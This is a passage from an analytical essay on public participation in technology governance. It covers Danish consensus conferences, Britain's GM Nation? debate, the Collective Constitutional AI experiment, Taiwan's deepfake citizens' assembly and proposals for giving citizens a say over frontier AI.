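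These reports were not binding, but some had an effect. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, parliament kept genetically engineered animals out of a national research programme. After another in 1989, it restricted food irradiation to dried spices. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences' impact in the 1990s, found that members of parliament knew of them and used them in debates, though the conferences seldom changed a law directly. When American researchers copied the method in 1997 for a panel on telecommunications, the political scientist David Guston found that the participants learned a good deal but policy hardly changed. The Danish panels probably had more influence because parliament had created and funded the Board. The government withdrew that funding after 2011, and the Board became an independent foundation.

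Fifteen people are also too few to represent a country. If one person in ten holds a certain view, about 21 per cent of fifteen-person panels (0.9^15) would reach their consensus without a member who holds it.

Britain tried to involve far more people in 2003, before deciding whether to allow genetically modified crops. The government funded a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran. Over about six weeks that summer, people held some 675 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who returned one said they did not want the crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

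Critics objected that the participants had selected themselves. The organisers had foreseen this and had also recruited 77 people who had not volunteered for the debate. These recruits met in small groups, went away to learn about the subject, and met again. They were less hostile and much less certain than the people who returned questionnaires, though they became more wary as they learned more. The official evaluators, who included Tom Horlick-Jones and Nick Pidgeon, also surveyed the general public afterwards and found that 36 per cent opposed genetically modified food, 13 per cent supported it, and the rest were undecided or had no strong view.

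Collecting more replies does not correct for self-selection. Suppose the public divides as the survey found, and opponents are ten times as likely as the undecided to fill in a questionnaire, and supporters four times as likely. For every 51 replies from the undecided, there will be 360 from opponents and 52 from supporters. Whether a thousand people reply or a million, opponents will make up 78 per cent of the replies, although they are only 36 per cent of the public.

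The debate was not binding. In March 2004 the government refused two types of genetically modified crop because field trials had shown that the weedkillers used with them harmed wildlife, and approved a type of genetically modified maize subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain has still not grown genetically modified crops commercially, so the people who filled in the questionnaires got what they wanted. But supermarkets had already dropped genetically modified ingredients, and their decision probably mattered more than the debate.

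### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to train a model on principles taken from the public. Anthropic trains its models by a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a list of principles, the "constitution", to judge which of two possible answers is better. Anthropic's staff normally write this list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

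The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and off-topic statements, which left 275.

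Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and a statement needed about 0.72 to get into the constitution. For example, a statement that 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group agree with scores 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38, and fails. If the larger group has two-thirds of the voters, the statement fails even though 77 per cent of all voters agree with it. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets in.

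*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair, since a large majority can lose under this formula. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. Disabled people, for example, were probably spread across both groups and could not have blocked anything by voting together. They did well in this case because both groups supported a principle about making AI accessible to them.

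The researchers trained two models identically, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what an AI should do than what it shouldn't. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. People who tried both models found no clear difference in helpfulness, but rated the one using Anthropic's constitution slightly better at avoiding harm. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

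So public input changed the model without making it less capable, but it is harder to say whether it gave the participants what they wanted. They had read one another's statements but had not questioned any experts, and nobody reported asking them to compare the two models afterwards. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models obey particular principles.

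The participants also did not have to make hard choices. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. People can easily agree that an AI should be honest and kind, but they disagree about what it should do when a kind answer would be dishonest. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

### What followed the experiment

The companies have kept asking the public questions but have given it little power. Hélène Landemore reviewed their record in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She points out that Anthropic's new constitution, published that January, was written by a small internal team with help from outside experts and the model itself. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used its models and what they hoped for. The sample was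 far larger than in 2023, but the users were describing their hopes, not choosing principles.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and then two smaller rounds on generative AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

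Some researchers would rather work with governments. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for publicly owned models, in which citizens help to draft a constitution, test a model trained on it, criticise the results and revise the text. Voters would have more control over such a model than over a private one, because they could vote out the government that owned it. But many of them would keep using private models if those worked better, and the public constitution would have no effect on those models.

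Other researchers hope that AI can spare people from having to attend. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person in a discussion with other agents. At first the agents, which represented simulated people, had to write a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every group agreed at the earliest possible moment, so the researchers gave them a harder task, dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

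In nearly 6,000 of these simulated discussions, agents won more for their clients when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later also did better, as did those running on Anthropic's model. In a show of hands, a stubborn person's vote counts the same as an agreeable person's, but an agent's influence could depend on how well its client writes instructions or which model the client can afford.

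Then 746 real people tried the budget task in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by telling their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent ranked second, and leaving everything to one AI ranked last. People also changed their minds more when they took part themselves. If deliberation is meant to help people form better opinions, and not just to record the ones they have, an agent can't do much of that for someone who isn't there.

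### Assemblies on AI

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide and cites growing evidence that they reduce polarisation. But Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that this wave has been mainly European and mainly about the climate, and that senior American officials showed little interest in it under either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. He also distinguishes assemblies, which write proposals, from the deliberative polls developed by James Fishkin at Stanford, which measure what people think after discussing a subject. He considers these polls interactive surveys that give people no chance to work out a proposal together.

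Taiwan has the clearest example of an assembly on AI that led to a law. In 2024 criminals were using deepfakes, realistic AI-generated videos or images of real people, in online advertisements for fraudulent investments. The digital ministry, which Audrey Tang then headed, sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers. From the volunteers, it chose a group of 447 that resembled the population, and they discussed the problem online in groups of ten. Tang says that AI only facilitated the discussions, and that participants had to persuade the other nine people in their group before an idea could go forward.

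The participants supported making platforms verify their advertisers and take responsibility for fraudulent advertisements. According to Tang, more than 85 per cent were happy with the final proposals and the rest could live with them. Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams had fallen by more than 94 per cent in 2025. The assembly met in March, and the legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and one against fraud in July, according to an interview published by archive.tw (2025).

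This is a better result than almost any other consultation on technology has achieved. The assembly had no legal power, but no party had a majority in the legislature, and all of them could easily support proposals that a cross-section of the public had already accepted. However, this account comes from the minister who organised the assembly, and the fall in scams may be partly due to the police, or to criminals switching to other methods. Fraud was also a favourable topic, since nobody in Taiwan defends it and most of the cost fell on large foreign platforms. The 447 participants resembled the population in characteristics such as age, but they had all volunteered, unlike most people who received the message. Tang describes how Taiwan has since used the method for other questions, including the government's own use of AI.

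Tang says that California has borrowed some of these ideas for its programme Engaged California. The programme opened to all residents in May 2026, with AI as its subject. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support: holding companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use it safely. The governor's office says that the recommendations will help to guide policy, but this does not commit it to any specific action. The results also have the same weakness as those of "GM Nation?", because anyone could join and Californians who are worried about AI had more reason to take part than those who seldom think about it.

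### Two proposals for the frontier

All of these exercises dealt with how people use AI or how a chatbot behaves. Two recent proposals would give the public a say in whether or how fast companies build the most powerful systems.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed ban. The ban would therefore continue until the public agreed to lift it, whereas the Swiss moratorium ends unless parliament renews it. This difference determines the outcome when the public is closely divided, as it was over Zwentendorf, where neither side had strong support by any definition. The reactor would have stayed off under a rule that required strong support to start it, but would have started under a rule that required strong opposition to stop it.

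The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. In practice, governments would have to pass domestic laws against the work, agree on a treaty so that companies could not move abroad, and inspect one another's data centres. Many of the tools for this don't exist yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, says that the world lacks the technical and political means to control the pace of progress.

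*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang gave their proposed global citizens' assembly a more specific job, as the trusted witness they think the stag hunt over AI needs. The assembly would be independent of companies and governments, and would not force anyone to slow down.

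An inspector's independence can matter as much as competence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is keeping a promise to hold back, and will hold back itself only if the chance is above one half. If an inspector who is right nine times in ten reports that the rival is keeping its promise, the chance rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86 per cent, and the government holds back. Now suppose the rival pays the inspector, who always gives a good report to a country that keeps its promise but also, four times in five, to one that breaks it. The same report then raises the chance only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.48), or 45 per cent, and the government races.

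But people chosen by lot can't tell by themselves whether a data centre is training a new model. They would have to rely on inspectors, so the assembly would add little to the evidence. It could do more by setting the limits that inspectors check, which the companies would otherwise set. Each government must also trust the members from its rival, and someone who has to go home to an authoritarian country can't easily accuse its government of cheating.

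Landemore's own essay of August 2026 sets out a faster plan, in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and would draft a constitution for AI within months. Groups of people would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would debate the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, change or replace the text. No court could enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects that countries that refused to take part would lose diplomatic trust, favourable supplies of chips and access to joint safety research.

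The governments and companies that control the research and the chips would have to impose those costs. Most are in the United States or allied countries, so the plan could pressure a small country but hardly the United States. Landemore admits that many signatories violate the Declaration every day, but argues that an imperfect standard is better than none.

### Who chooses the questions

A company that pays for a consultation usually chooses its topic. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting and removed some that the public submitted, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because a new constitution could not give the model that ability. Huang and colleagues think, probably correctly, that their opening statements made little difference, since the participants soon added hundreds of their own. But the researchers had made the main choice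 earlier, when they asked how a chatbot should behave rather than whether Anthropic should build more powerful ones. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of American political life, and asking the public to improve some of those rules leaves the firms in charge of the rest.

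Landemore's plan is open to the same objection, because its first stage would run on the companies' own models. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. If such models summarised humanity's opinions, the summaries might well be skewed towards the models' values. In response, she proposes publishing regional differences instead of a single average, having several models produce competing drafts and recording where they differ, and letting human assemblies overrule the result. She wants the United Nations to convene the last assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

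The Danish conferences had a simpler answer and let the panel write the questions. But people can ask only about dangers they have heard of. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that concluded air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians might have quoted that conclusion for years. The post predicts that in most countries an assembly on AI would not bring up the risk of losing control of AI.

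One remedy is to hold assemblies repeatedly, and another is to give them tasks that depend less on forecasting. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Ordinary people are well placed to do both, and neither task requires predicting what the next model can do.

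### Money and borders

A deeper objection is that companies with enough money can ignore or reverse whatever the public decides. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that corporations have lobbied hard to change democratic institutions for the sake of efficiency. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that companies can move between countries while regulators can't, and that governments that buy AI for policing and defence have their own reasons to keep it secret. He thinks autonomous AI will eventually escape the law altogether, because an algorithm has no intentions to judge and does not fear punishment.

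The last step does not follow. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts can still make its owner pay for a bite. Governments are also stronger than Veitch suggests. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, until the company added age checks and explained how it used people's data. Austria's vote is further evidence against him, since voters rejected a reactor that the government, the electricity companies, the main industrial association and the trade union federation all wanted and had already paid for.

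Still, the reactor's owners could not move it to another country, while an AI company can train a model wherever there are enough chips and electricity, and sell it almost anywhere. Public decisions are therefore most likely to hold where a company needs something it can't get elsewhere, such as customers in a particular country or permission to build on a particular site. That gives the public some power over how people use AI and where companies put data centres, but much less over what companies develop. Ownership, the issue Doppelt raises, makes the problem worse, because a company can refuse a public request even when moving would be too expensive.

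The last difficulty is that one country's decision does not bind another. Austrians had voted against nuclear power, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started a nuclear power station at Temelín, about thirty miles from the Austrian border. Protesters from Austria blocked the border crossings, and their government won some promises about safety, but the plant still runs. An accident there could harm Austrians, who had no vote in the Czech decision.

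Trump's case against a slowdown is that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). This objection has force against a small country that hopes to stop superintelligence by refusing to build it, but much less against rules on how a technology is used. Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertisements covers foreign platforms that sell advertising there, whatever other countries decide, and Swiss farmers can do without genetically modified crops while Americans grow them.

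People who want frontier AI development to require public consent have to find a way to ask several countries at once. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make local assemblies and global deliberation part of the United Nations' talks on governing AI. But a few countries matter far more than the others, and the two that matter most could not hold a vote like Austria's, because China does not allow free votes on national policy and the American constitution does not provide for a national referendum. California lets residents put laws on the ballot, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A statewide vote could bind those companies within California, unless they moved the work elsewhere or Congress overruled the state.
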